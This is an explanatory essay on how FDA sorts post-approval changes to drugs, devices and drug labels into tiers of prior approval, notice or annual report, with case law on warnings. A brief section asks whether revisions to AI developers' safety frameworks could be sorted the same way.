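# Tiered change notification for approved drugs and medical devices, and its use for AI safety policies

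## Why must a company tell FDA when it changes an approved product?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Its reviewers examine a company's evidence before a product reaches the market, but products keep changing afterward. Suppliers close, machines wear out, chemists develop better laboratory tests, and doctors report side effects that nobody saw in the trials. Each time a company changes a product in response, someone has to decide whether FDA needs to review the change and whether the company must wait for that review.

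A company must tell FDA about changes because FDA approves that company's product as the company has described it, not the molecule in general. The approval covers the formula, the manufacturing process and site, the tests used to check the product, and the agreed label. If the company changes one of these without telling FDA, patients may receive something that FDA never assessed, under a name and label that suggest it did.

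### What an approval fixes

The main route to approval for a medicine is the new drug application, or NDA. Every new drug sold in the United States since 1938 has needed one, according to FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)*. Reviewers use it to decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use and its benefits outweigh its risks, what the label should contain, and whether the company's manufacturing methods and controls are good enough to preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. Most of the changes discussed below relate to the manufacturing decision.

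Under the federal regulation *Content and format of an NDA* (eCFR), the description must list every component the company uses in manufacture, including those that do not end up in the finished product. It must also include the name and address of each manufacturer, the manufacturing and packaging procedures, the tests with their acceptance limits, the stability data behind the expiry date, and a production record that describes the equipment. If FDA asks for samples, the company must send enough for the agency to run each test in the application three times.

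That description is the baseline against which FDA and the company judge any later change. The company may include alternatives in its application from the start, such as a second source for an ingredient or another analytical method, and using one of them later does not count as a change. Beyond those alternatives, eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* requires the company to notify FDA about each change to each condition that the approved application establishes, and to describe the change fully.

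Suppose a tablet maker switches to a cheaper inactive ingredient and the tablets now dissolve more slowly. The active ingredient and the dose are the same, and doctors and patients have no way of noticing the change. The drug is still approved, but the clinical trials behind that approval tested a slightly different product, one that dissolved faster. The switch might be harmless, but nobody outside the company can check unless the company reports it.

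Makers of generic medicines use a shorter application, the abbreviated new drug application (ANDA). A 1984 law lets FDA approve a generic without a repeat of the original animal studies and clinical trials. The maker instead shows bioequivalence, meaning that its version delivers the same amount of active ingredient into the bloodstream in the same time as the brand-name drug. According to FDA's *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA)*, a generic must also be comparable in dosage form, strength, route of administration, quality and intended use. An approved generic must therefore match another company's drug as well as its own approved description, and a careless manufacturing change could make it differ from that drug.

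Vaccines, blood components, gene therapies and proteins made with recombinant DNA need a biologics licence application (BLA). The company submits laboratory and clinical data and describes the facility, production process and quality controls. FDA issues a licence only if the facility also meets its standards. According to FDA's *Biologics License Applications (BLAs) for CBER-Regulated Products*, the agency aims to complete a standard review within ten months of filing and a priority review within six. The baseline also includes people, since eCFR's *Changes to an approved application* requires a licence holder to report changes in "responsible personnel".

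Devices have two main routes to market, which establish different things. Premarket approval (PMA) is for Class III devices, which sustain life, matter greatly in preventing impairment of health, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. It is FDA's most stringent device application. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the applicant must supply enough valid scientific evidence to assure the agency that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Approval covers one device from one applicant. FDA's *PMA Approvals* likens it to an approved NDA and calls it "in effect, a private license".

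Most lower-risk devices that need a review go through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after the section of the law. The company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDA then "clears" the device, usually within 90 days and typically without inspecting the factory first, according to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that a 510(k) relies on this comparison, whereas a PMA requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness.

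A clearance therefore fixes less about a device than an approval does. It establishes that a device with a given intended use and given technical characteristics is as safe and effective as its predicate. The holder decides whether a later modification could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and must submit a new 510(k) only if it could or if the intended use changes. FDA has had trouble drawing that line almost since the device law of 1976, as it acknowledges in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017).

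### The worn mixer

A tablet factory blends its active powder with inactive ones before pressing the mixture into tablets, so that each tablet holds the same amount of the drug. If the powders mix badly, one tablet may hold too much and the next too little. The approved application includes the mixer in its production record, so replacing a worn-out mixer affects the baseline that FDA approved.

FDA could insist on reviewing the replacement mixer before the factory sells anything made with it. The same rule would then cover every other machine, supplier, test method and bottle cap, for every approved drug. While waiting for approval, which is nearly always granted, the factory would have to stop production or keep using an ageing machine. Companies would have good reason to put off improvements, and patients might find the drug out of stock. Reviewers would also have less time to examine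 dangerous changes.

These burdens have arisen in practice. Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA calls for annual reports of postapproval manufacturing changes* (2014) reported FDA's observation that the number of manufacturing supplements, the filings that ask it to accept a change to an approved application, had been rising for several years. FDA responded by listing changes so unlikely to affect quality that companies could simply report them once a year. When FDA proposed its current drug rules in 1999, companies had argued in many of the comments that Congress wanted regulation that did not "unduly impede innovation or product availability", with only a small number of changes needing permission in advance. The companies had a commercial interest in arguing this, but the delay they described would affect patients too.

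The opposite policy is to review nothing after the first approval. The company could then install any mixer it liked, and later change the formula, drop a test and move production to a site no inspector had seen. Each change might seem sensible to the company. After enough of them, the approval would describe a product the company no longer made, and a company that had spent years on trials to win approval would be under no more outside control than one that had skipped them.

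It is largely possible to know in advance which differences between mixers matter. FDA's *SUPAC-IR/MR* (1999), a guidance document on equipment changes for tablets and capsules, sorted machines by operating principle and then by design. A V-blender is a V-shaped container that tumbles the powder. Swapping one manufacturer's V-blender for another's generally did not count as a change in operating principle. Swapping it for a ribbon blender did, because a ribbon blender pushes the powder around mechanically instead of tumbling it. A move from a V-blender to a bin tumbler, which also tumbles the powder but has a different shape, fell in between. FDA thought this change would probably not need advance approval if the company had validated the process on the new machine. The company could choose which type of filing to make, but it had to have its data and reasoning ready in case FDA asked.

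The guidance's tables named specific equipment, and some readers mistook them for a list of machines that FDA required. In *SUPAC* (2014), FDA removed the tables because it was concerned that this misreading could discourage new manufacturing technology, but it kept the classes. (FDA's web page labels this revision a draft.) In March 2026, FDA asked the public whether the whole family of guidance needed updating (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on overhaul of its SUPAC guidelines*). A system that sorts changes by risk has to be updated as knowledge of what can go wrong changes.

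### Three tiers

FDA resolves the dilemma by basing the extent and timing of its oversight on a change's potential for harm. In the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, it described this approach in 2004 as continued close scrutiny of the changes most likely to affect how a drug performs, and less scrutiny of the rest. Changes to drugs and biologics therefore fall into three general tiers.

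| Tier | Potential to harm the product's quality, and so its safety or effectiveness | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Substantial | Ask FDA, and wait for its approval before distributing product made with the change |
| Notify first | Moderate | Give FDA notice before or on making the change, and distribute unless FDA objects |
| Report later | Minimal | Make the change, and record it in the next annual report |

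The new V-blender belongs in the bottom row because, for most drugs, the regulations list replacement with equipment of the same design and operating principle as a change for the annual report. The ribbon blender mixes differently, so the company would have to assess how much that might alter the tablets, and the change is more likely to belong in a higher row. A new formula normally belongs in the top row.

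FDA assigns a change to a tier based on the potential effect of that type of change, before anyone at the agency has looked at what the particular change did. A reformulation needs prior approval even if it turns out to be an improvement. If the tier depended on the actual effect, FDA would have to review every change in full before it could assign a tier.

Under the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing changes* provision, a company must validate the effects of any manufacturing change on a drug, major or not, before distributing the drug made with that change. Even an entry in an annual report must include the date of the change, the data from the company's studies and a statement that the company assessed the effects. The tier determines only when FDA sees this work and whether the company must wait for FDA before distributing the changed drug.

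The company makes the first judgement about which tier its change belongs in, so it has an incentive to choose one that is too low. For a middle-tier change, the company must usually wait 30 days after FDA receives the notice before distributing the changed product. FDA can block distribution within that time by replying that the change needs prior approval or that information is missing. For some categories of middle-tier change, the company may start distributing as soon as FDA has the filing, but FDA can order it to stop if the agency later disapproves the change. FDA cannot object to a bottom-tier change in advance, because it learns of the change only once it is in place. If a maker of biologics repeatedly breaks the reporting rules, FDA may require it to get approval for every change it proposes.

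FDA may move a type of change to a higher or lower reporting category, by regulation or guidance, as evidence accumulates. In 2004 it gave this flexibility as a reason for keeping the regulations broad and leaving the specifics to guidance. Devices have their own graded system, which relies more on the manufacturer's judgement, especially for devices cleared through a 510(k).

### A document with no such rule

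Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now publish safety frameworks, which work a little like the safety sections of an application. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks that twelve companies published following a 2024 summit in Seoul. The names vary ("responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework", "frontier safety framework"), but a typical one sets out how the company looks for risks, which model capabilities would trigger stronger safeguards, what those safeguards are, when the company would pause, and who decides. A company can normally revise its framework alone, although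 laws in the European Union and California now refer to these documents. The paper found that some commitments appeared to have weakened across revisions without clear justification. It also found that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment when a company publishes no change log or reasons.

AI safety frameworks pose much the same dilemma as the mixer. If a developer needed permission to fix a typing error or adopt a better test, it would revise its framework less often than it should, in a field where tests go out of date quickly. Yet its commitments mean little if it can rewrite any of them at will, including the one about when to pause. There are also large differences between the two cases. For one, FDA approves the description of a drug, whereas a developer usually publishes the first version of its safety framework without outside approval. Could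 a regulator, or anyone else, still sort revisions of these frameworks by the harm each could do, so that some wait for approval, some need notice first, and the rest go into a later report?

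## How does FDA sort changes to an approved drug?

FDA's rule for changes to approved drugs is section 314.70 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to brand-name drugs, and a companion section extends it to generics. The rule splits the middle of the three general tiers in two, which makes four reporting categories. For a major change, a company files a prior approval supplement (PAS) and waits for FDA's decision. For a moderate change, it files either a "changes being effected in 30 days" supplement (CBE-30) and waits 30 days, or a "changes being effected" supplement (CBE-0), which requires no wait. The company reports minor changes in its annual report.

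### From a change to a category

The company first has to determine whether it must report the change at all. FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004), the main guidance on the rule, says companies don't have to notify FDA of editorial corrections, such as fixing a spelling mistake or reformatting a batch record.

Before distributing a drug made with a change, the company must assess how the change affects five attributes named in the law: identity, strength, quality, purity and potency, as far as they bear on safety or effectiveness. Strength includes whether each tablet holds the same amount of drug. Quality covers physical, chemical and biological properties, and purity covers impurities and breakdown products. Potency includes how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream.

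Neither Congress nor FDA attached a number to the "substantial", "moderate" or "minimal" potential for harm that decides the category, so sorting a change depends largely on the examples listed for each level. The first examples are in the U.S. Code. A change to a drug's formula or specifications (the tests it must pass and the limits for passing them) is major unless FDA exempts it. A company that alters its formula therefore can't avoid the major category just by arguing that the potential for harm is small. A change is also major if FDA requires a clinical study to show that the new version is equivalent to the old, and FDA can add other types of major change.

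Each filing must list all the changes it contains. FDA recommends describing them in enough detail for its staff to tell quickly whether the company picked the right category.

### The four categories

A PAS must describe the proposed change in detail, name the products and manufacturing sites it affects, explain the studies that the company carried out and include the data. For sterilization processes and some biological products, the company adds its validation protocols and a list of its operating procedures. The examples in eCFR include:

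- a new formula;
- a change to the steps that keep a sterile product sterile;
- a new way of making the active ingredient that might alter its impurities;
- a new packaging material, such as plastic in place of glass, that might also affect impurities.

Changes to a drug also need prior approval if FDA is assessing the validity of the drug's application because it has significant questions about the integrity of the data.

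The rule sets no time limit for FDA's decision on a PAS. A company can ask for a faster review for public health reasons, such as a drug shortage, or because a delay would cause it extraordinary hardship. FDA is most likely to accept a hardship claim after a catastrophe, such as a fire, or another event the company could not have foreseen.

FDA's review-time goals come from its agreements with industry on user fees, which companies pay toward the cost of review. The current agreements, PDUFA VII for brand-name drugs and GDUFA III for generics, run to the end of September 2027. Under PDUFA VII, FDA aims to act on 90% of PASs for manufacturing changes within four months of receipt. The standard goal for generics is six months, or ten if FDA needs to inspect a factory first. FDA can meet the goal by rejecting the change, and missing it doesn't give the company the right to ship the changed drug.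 Craven (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reported in August that the agency had published its proposed commitments for the next round of both programs.

A CBE-30 contains the same information as a PAS, plus a full explanation of the reason for the change and the date the company will make it. Some of the rule's examples apply only to proteins and similar products, such as an increase in production scale during the finishing steps that involves different equipment. For an ordinary tablet, the examples are changing the packaging in a way that does not affect the drug's quality, and relaxing a limit or dropping a test to match an official compendium. A compendium is a published collection of quality standards, in the United States chiefly the United States Pharmacopeia (USP).

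FDA explained in the Federal Register why relaxing a limit didn't need its permission in this case. The USP had already reviewed the new limit, and FDA and the public had had a chance to comment on it. But nobody at FDA had considered what the limit would mean for each individual drug, so the agency moved the change down only one tier and still wanted 30 days' notice.

If FDA does not object within the 30 days, the company may ship the changed drug while the supplement remains under review. FDA can still disapprove the supplement and order the company to stop distributing the drug, so shipping before approval is a commercial risk.

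With a CBE-0, the company takes that risk from the start. FDA designates in advance which types of change qualify. They include an added test or tighter control that gives more assurance of quality, a new container size or shape for a non-sterile product such as a liquid, and certain stronger safety warnings on the label.

A change's category depends partly on whether it tightens or loosens control. A company can add a quality test under a CBE-0. Dropping the same test later would change the specifications, which normally requires a PAS, or a CBE-30 if the company is following the compendium.

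The annual report takes the rest. Besides equipment of the same design, the rule's examples include:

- a later expiry date, if the company has full shelf-life data collected under a protocol that FDA approved;
- an alternative laboratory method that is at least as good as the approved one;
- a code stamped into an ordinary tablet;
- the removal of an ingredient that only adds color.

The report is due within 60 days of the anniversary of the drug's approval, so FDA may learn of a minor change more than a year after the company made it.

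### How guidance can lighten a category

Paragraph (a)(3) of the rule lets FDA override the rule's lists. If another regulation or a guidance document provides for a less burdensome notice of a particular change, the company must follow that document instead.

This gives FDA's guidance unusual force. Guidance documents normally aren't binding. They describe the agency's current thinking, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. The main 2004 guidance carries that disclaimer, but FDA added a note that the document "does have binding effect" where it adjusts reporting categories. Paragraph (a)(3) only covers moves to a less burdensome category. To move a type of change to a more burdensome one, FDA can use the statute, which allows it to declare a change major by regulation or guidance.

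Tablet colors are a recent example of guidance at work. Replacing one dye with another changes the formula, so it starts out as a major change, and FDA treated it as one in a 1997 question-and-answer document. FDA's *Replacing Color Additives in Approved or Marketed Drug Products* (2025), a draft guidance, would move most of these swaps to a CBE-30. FDA reasoned that a color it already permits in drugs is unlikely to harm any of the five attributes. (It cited its power under the statute to reclassify changes, not paragraph (a)(3), but the effect on a company would be the same.)

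Under the draft's conditions, the company should have at least three months of stability data when it files. If the old dye also protected the drug from light, the company should show that the new one does too. A PAS may still be necessary if the company adjusts other inactive ingredients by more than 5% of the tablet's weight, or if the drug's users, such as newborns, require a more extensive assessment.

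Eglovitch (2025), in *Pharma groups suggest changes to FDA’s guidance on replacing color additives*, reported that the trade groups for brand-name and generic companies largely supported the draft, but the brand-name group found it ambiguous about which replacements would still need a PAS. Colorcon, which makes inactive ingredients, questioned why FDA had issued the draft, because FDA's 2014 guidance on annual reports already offered flexibility. The 2014 guidance had superseded the reporting recommendations in all other guidance, according to *FDA Unveils New Guidance on Reporting Post-Approval Changes* (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2014). FDA can change guidance faster than a regulation, but the documents accumulate, and a company may have to read several of them to find out which category applies. At the end of May 2026, FDA still listed the color guidance as a draft.

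### The SUPAC levels

FDA sorts changes in most detail in its SUPAC ("scale-up and post-approval changes") guidances, which include the mixer classes. The first, *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes* (1995), covers ordinary tablets and capsules. It relied on an earlier version of the clause on lighter notice, under which companies "may" use the lighter route, whereas the current rule uses "must".

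For inactive ingredients, the guidance defines three levels of change. A Level 1 change is unlikely to have any detectable effect on the tablet's quality and performance, a Level 2 change could have a significant effect, and a Level 3 change is likely to have one. Within Level 1, a company can raise or lower the filler, which makes up much of a tablet's bulk, by up to 5% of the tablet's total weight. The limit is 0.5% for the binder, which holds the tablet together, and 0.25% for magnesium stearate, a lubricant. In a 400 mg tablet, that allows a change of 20 mg in the filler but only 1 mg in the magnesium stearate. All the changes together must not exceed 5%. The Level 2 limits are double these. Adding a new ingredient is generally a Level 3 change.

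The company must measure each change from the approved target formula, even if it has already made smaller adjustments. Otherwise it could shift the filler by 5% one year and another 5% the next, and end up with a substantially different tablet through Level 1 changes alone.

The level also determines how much evidence the company needs. At Level 1 it runs the usual tests and puts one batch into long-term stability testing. At Level 2 it also has to show that the tablet still dissolves properly. If the drug dissolves and passes through the gut wall easily, it is enough for 85% of it to dissolve within 15 minutes. For other drugs the company compares the old and new tablets at several points in time, and FDA offered a formula for the comparison:

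f₂ = 50 × log₁₀ { 100 × [1 + (1/n) Σ (Rₜ − Tₜ)²]^(−1/2) }

Here R and T are the percentages of the drug dissolved from the two versions at time t, and n is the number of time points. The formula squares the gap at each time point, averages the squares and converts the result to a scale on which identical tablets score 100. A score between 50 and 100 suggests that the two versions are similar. If the new tablet is 5 percentage points behind at every time point, the score is about 65, and if it is 10 points behind, the score is just under 50. Two versions can therefore typically differ by almost 10 points and still score above the cutoff of 50.

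A Level 3 change to the ingredients calls for a full bioequivalence study, in which each volunteer takes both versions on separate occasions and researchers compare the drug levels in their blood. The company can skip the study if it has already shown that laboratory results reliably predict what happens in the body. Some drugs, such as warfarin and lithium, have a narrow range between too low a dose and too high a dose. For these drugs, any ingredient change that exceeds the Level 1 limits counts as Level 3.

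The levels do not correspond neatly to reporting categories, as the 1995 recommendations show. (There was only one kind of CBE supplement at the time.)

| Kind of change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive ingredients | Annual report | PAS | PAS |
| Manufacturing site | Same facility: annual report | Same campus or adjacent blocks: CBE | Different campus: CBE |
| Batch size | Up to 10 times the test batch: annual report | Beyond 10 times: CBE | None |
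| Equipment | Same design and operating principle: annual report | Different design and principle: PAS | None |
| Process | Within validated ranges: annual report | Outside those ranges: CBE | Different type of process: PAS |

Moving production to another city is a Level 3 change, but it needed only a CBE supplement if the company kept the same equipment, procedures and controls. A Level 2 change to the ingredients needed a PAS. FDA evidently considered moving an unchanged process to a new site less risky for the tablet than moderately changing its ingredients. The main 2004 guidance replaces these recommendations where the two conflict, but it has little on ingredients, so FDA left the SUPAC categories for ingredient changes in place.

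### From research to law

The SUPAC categories came from laboratory work. In the 1990s, FDA funded research at the University of Maryland and elsewhere on which manufacturing changes affect how tablets perform. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Uppsala University studied how easily different drugs pass through the gut wall, which is one of the properties that determine which tests a Level 2 change needs.

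Congress wrote the risk-based approach into law in November 1997, as section 506A of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section was to take effect when FDA issued regulations or after 24 months, whichever came first. FDA proposed a rule in June 1999 but had not finished it when the 24 months ran out that November, so it issued interim guidance. The final rule, which FDA issued in April 2004 and which took effect on 22 June, split the old CBE supplement into the CBE-30 and the CBE-0.

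FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) was meant to reduce paperwork. FDA estimated that the rule would move about 1,283 manufacturing changes from supplements to annual reports. The previous regulations had required prior approval for every change of manufacturing site for a finished drug, although FDA's SUPAC guidance had already relaxed this for some products. Several companies and trade groups had complained that the proposed rule would add categories and documentation.

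The new rule could have increased the number of supplements in one way that FDA had not intended. Companies noticed that the CBE-30 entry on compendium limits could apply every time the USP relaxed or dropped a test, even a test for an inactive ingredient. In November 2004, FDA announced in *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA; Specifications* that it did not intend to take action against companies that kept putting such changes in their annual reports, and it promised clearer guidance. The regulation still contained the CBE-30 requirement in August 2026.

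The SUPAC guidances date from 1995 to 1997, except for the equipment addendum. In its March request for comments, *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry* (2026), FDA said the core principle was still relevant. But it acknowledged that some recommendations might conflict with newer international guidelines, including ICH Q12, which gives companies more freedom to manage changes themselves. It asked companies whether they could easily tell a change's level from the guidances, and whether FDA should merge them into one document.

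Two US industry groups and one Indian group called for the SUPAC guidelines to be modernized and better aligned with the international ICH guidelines, according to RAPS's *Pharma groups say SUPAC guidelines should be updated, better aligned with ICH*. After requests for more time, FDA (2026) reopened the comment period until 13 July. FDA does not appear to have issued revised guidance by mid-August.

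### Four changes to one tablet

Suppose a tablet maker wants to add an inactive ingredient, relax one limit to match the United States Pharmacopeia (USP) and introduce a quality test. FDA receives a supplement for each change on 1 March. The company also replaces its mixer with one of the same design and operating principle.

| Change | Category | Earliest date for shipping tablets made with it |
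|---|---|---|
| New inactive ingredient | PAS | When FDA approves it. Goal for FDA to act: 1 July for a brand-name drug, 1 September for a generic, or 1 January for a generic that needs an inspection |
| Limit relaxed to match the USP | CBE-30 | 31 March, unless FDA objects |
| Added quality test | CBE-0 | 1 March |
| Mixer of the same design | Annual report | As soon as the company has assessed the effects |

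The company will probably have to complete a bioequivalence study before it files for the new ingredient, which would make the total wait longer than four months. The relaxed limit could also be delayed, because if FDA replies on 20 March that some data are missing, the company must hold the tablets back until it has supplied them. But if FDA still follows its November 2004 policy, the company could put the relaxed limit in its annual report and avoid the 30-day wait.

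These dates also assume that the four changes are unrelated. If the company added the quality test to check the new ingredient, those two changes are related, and FDA recommends filing related changes under the strictest category that any of them would need alone. The company would then wait for approval of the PAS before using the test. The 1995 SUPAC guidance does not cover several changes submitted at once, and it advises companies to contact FDA's reviewers about them. In any case, the company cannot ship tablets containing the new ingredient until FDA approves that change. Until then, if the test is unrelated to the ingredient, the company can keep selling the old formula, made in the new mixer and checked with the extra test.

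## Why may a drug company strengthen a warning at once but not weaken it?

FDA lets a company add a quality test more easily than drop one, and it treats drug labels similarly. A company that learns of a new danger may add a warning as soon as FDA receives its CBE-0 supplement, but it needs approval before it removes or weakens a warning.

The main argument for this difference is that patients may suffer irreversible injuries while a necessary warning is delayed, whereas FDA can reject a mistaken warning when it reviews the change. Companies also have a commercial reason to play down the risks of their own drugs, so FDA has more reason to check the removal of a warning than its addition. But needless warnings also do harm, and a company that fears lawsuits may want to warn about everything, so FDA has put limits on strengthening a warning before review.

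### Which label changes can go ahead

In drug law, the label includes both the sticker on the bottle and the often lengthy written material that goes to doctors and patients, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019). FDA's rules rank the risks in the label. Boxed warnings about death or serious injury are the most prominent, followed by contraindications (situations in which nobody should use the drug), then warnings and precautions, then adverse reactions.

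Under the rule in eCFR, most label changes need a PAS. A company may instead use a CBE-0 to add or strengthen any of the risk information just listed (apart from the summary discussed below), statements about abuse, dependence or overdose, or dosing instructions meant to make the drug safer to use. It may also use a CBE-0 to delete a false, misleading or unsupported claim about what the drug treats. Since this deletion shortens the label, the test is whether the label becomes more cautious, not whether it gets longer.

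Suppose a company receives new reports of liver injury among patients who take its drug.

| Change to the label | Category |
|---|---|
| Add a warning about liver injury | CBE-0 |
| Mention that warning in the label's summary | PAS |
| Soften or delete the warning later | PAS |
| Add a new use for the drug | PAS |
| Delete a use that the evidence does not support | CBE-0 |
| Correct a spelling mistake | Annual report |

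The first row depends on two conditions, which FDA wrote into the rule in *Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs, Biologics, and Medical Devices* (2008). One is that the company must have "newly acquired information", meaning data that reveal risks of a different type, or of greater severity or frequency, than it had reported to FDA. The data can come from new clinical studies, reports of side effects or a new analysis of old data. New analyses matter because a few scattered injuries may look like chance until someone examines them together.

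The company also needs evidence, though not proof, that the drug causes the harm. Adding a warning requires "reasonable evidence" of a causal association, and listing an adverse reaction requires "some basis to believe" that one exists. FDA said that a company could meet the standard even if its evidence did not show that the drug was more likely than not the cause, and that filing a CBE-0 did not necessarily mean the drug had caused any injury.

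Once the evidence for a warning reaches this standard, the company is both allowed and required to update the label. Some commenters on the proposed rule wanted a lower standard for voluntary warnings. FDA refused, reading the law as setting both a "floor" and a "ceiling", under which a company could face liability for an unsubstantiated warning as well as for a missing one.

The summary in the table's second row is the "Highlights" section at the top of newer labels. Almost any change to it needs prior approval, even one that adds a warning. The exceptions, such as updating the revision date, go in the annual report. A company can add a new warning to the body of the label at once, but the summary, which a busy doctor is more likely to read, can't mention it until FDA approves the change. This slows down new warnings, but it may help keep the important ones visible, because each extra line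 in a short summary draws attention away from the others.

### Tests and limits

In manufacturing, the direction of a change matters most for tests and their limits. A company needs a PAS before it relaxes a limit, with a narrow exception for changes that follow the USP. A company that relaxes a limit to match the USP needs at most a CBE-30, and one that tightens a limit to match it can record the change in its annual report. A company that relaxes a limit further than the USP has done still needs a PAS.

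The direction of a change matters much less when a company alters the product or its manufacturing process. A new sterilization method, like a new formula, needs prior approval even if the company considers it an improvement. FDA can usually tell from a description that an extra test adds a check, but the company has to run studies to find out whether a new sterilization method works better than the old one.

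An extra warning changes how doctors and patients behave, whereas an extra test mostly costs the company money, even though both seem purely protective.

### The harm from too many warnings

FDA said it limited the fast route because over-warning may deter people from using a product appropriately and may overshadow more important warnings. It was particularly concerned that warnings about speculative risks "could discourage appropriate use of a beneficial drug".

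Fosamax, the drug in the *Albrecht* case, shows how this could happen. It treats osteoporosis in women after menopause by slowing the breakdown of old bone, which makes ordinary fractures less likely. Slowing that breakdown may also stop tiny cracks from healing, so that in rare cases the thigh bone breaks completely with little force. A woman who stops taking the drug because the warning alarms her becomes more likely to have an ordinary fracture. While FDA was studying the risk, it told patients not to stop taking the drug unless their healthcare professional told them to.

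Adding a warning can also give doctors too mild an impression of a risk. In 2008 Merck, which makes Fosamax, proposed to warn about "stress fractures", and FDA rejected the language. When Merck proposed the term again, FDA explained that most practitioners think of stress fractures as minor, while these breaks were serious. Deciding whether a change strengthens a label can therefore take expert judgement.

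Critics thought that FDA should worry instead about late warnings. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings* that FDA had already failed to satisfy the public's demand for prompt warnings. Other commenters pointed out that causation is often hard to establish and may require large trials. They argued that a company could delay a warning by claiming that the rule did not yet allow it. FDA replied that it was only clarifying its existing policy, and that "reasonable" evidence could take many forms.

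Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that the proposal would considerably strengthen companies' defense against lawsuits. The timing added to the suspicion because the federal government was then supporting a drug company in such a case.

Over-warning is a reasonable concern, but FDA already reviews each CBE-0 after the change and can reject it. The "ceiling" also seems to have had little effect in practice. By 2009, neither the drug company Wyeth nor the federal government could point to a case in which FDA had acted against a company for strengthening a warning through a CBE supplement. A slower problem is that labels will tend to grow, because companies can add warnings more easily than they can remove them.

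### Diana Levine's injury

The fast route matters in court because federal law overrides, or "pre-empts", state law where a company can't obey both. Patients who sue over a missing warning usually rely on state law, which requires a manufacturer to warn of dangers it knows or should know about. A company that could not lawfully have changed its label without FDA's permission can argue that it should not have to pay for failing to change it.

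Wyeth made this argument in *Wyeth v. Levine*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2009. Diana Levine went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000, and a physician assistant gave her Wyeth's drug Phenergan for nausea. The assistant used IV-push, a method of injecting a drug directly into a vein. The drug entered an artery, where it causes gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. Clinicians can almost entirely avoid this risk by letting the drug drip in with saline, because the drip does not flow properly if the needle has missed the vein. The label warned about injecting the drug into an artery, but not specifically about IV-push.

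A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to reflect her earlier settlement with the clinic. Wyeth said that federal law had prevented it from adding the stronger warning. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3, because Wyeth could have added it through a CBE supplement. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after Phenergan injections. The Court said that even under the 2008 wording, Wyeth could have analyzed those cases as they accumulated and used the analysis as its new information.

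The Court would have accepted Wyeth's defense if there had been "clear evidence" that FDA would have rejected the warning. The lower courts had found that neither FDA nor Wyeth gave more than passing attention to the choice between IV-push and a drip, though the dissenters thought FDA had paid it much more attention. The majority held that a manufacturer remains responsible for its label after FDA approves it, and must keep the warnings adequate for as long as the drug is on sale. Pink Sheet's *FDA Bolsters Warning On Phenergan Labeling At Urging Of Plaintiff's Attorney* reported that FDA later required stronger warnings for Phenergan.

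After *Wyeth*, patients could sue brand-name drug companies for failing to warn of a risk, because the CBE-0 allowed those companies to strengthen a warning at once.

### Why generic makers cannot warn alone

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for generics in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide, a digestive drug, for several years, and both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder. The Court cited studies that found the disorder in up to 29% of patients who took the drug for several years. Mensing and Demahy sued the generic manufacturers, claiming that their labels greatly understated the danger.

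A generic drug's label must match the brand-name drug's label, because FDA approves the generic based on the brand-name drug's evidence. FDA told the Court that this duty of "sameness" continues after approval. A generic maker may use a CBE-0 only to copy a change in the brand-name label or to follow FDA's instructions. It also can't send doctors a letter with substantial new warnings, because FDA counts such letters as labeling.

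FDA argued that the companies should still have proposed a stronger warning to it. If FDA had agreed, it would have worked with the brand-name manufacturer to change both labels. The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law pre-empted the claims because the companies could not have strengthened their labels without help from FDA and the brand-name manufacturer. If the women had received Reglan, the brand-name version that their doctors prescribed, they could have sued under *Wyeth*, but their pharmacists had lawfully substituted the generic. The majority conceded that the distinction "makes little sense" from the women's point of view, but said that it was for Congress or FDA to change the rules.

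Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, noted that generics made up 75% of prescriptions dispensed in the US, and cited studies finding that between a third and a half of generic drugs no longer had a brand-name equivalent on the market. A brand-name company that has stopped selling a drug has less reason to watch for new risks, while the companies still selling it can't act on what they find without the FDA's help.

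In November 2013, FDA proposed to give generic makers the same fast route as brand-name companies. A generic maker could have added a new warning to its label before the brand-name label changed. The change would probably have exposed generic makers to lawsuits like Levine's, since they could no longer have argued that they were powerless to warn. Manufacturers objected to the added costs and liability, and FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018. Generic makers still have to wait for the brand-name label to change or for FDA to act.

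### When FDA orders a warning

Until 2007, FDA had no statutory power to order a company to change the label of a drug already on sale. Congress granted that power in section 505(o)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If FDA learns of new safety information that it decides should be in the label, it must notify the company, which has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it thinks no change is needed. If they do not agree, FDA can order a change.

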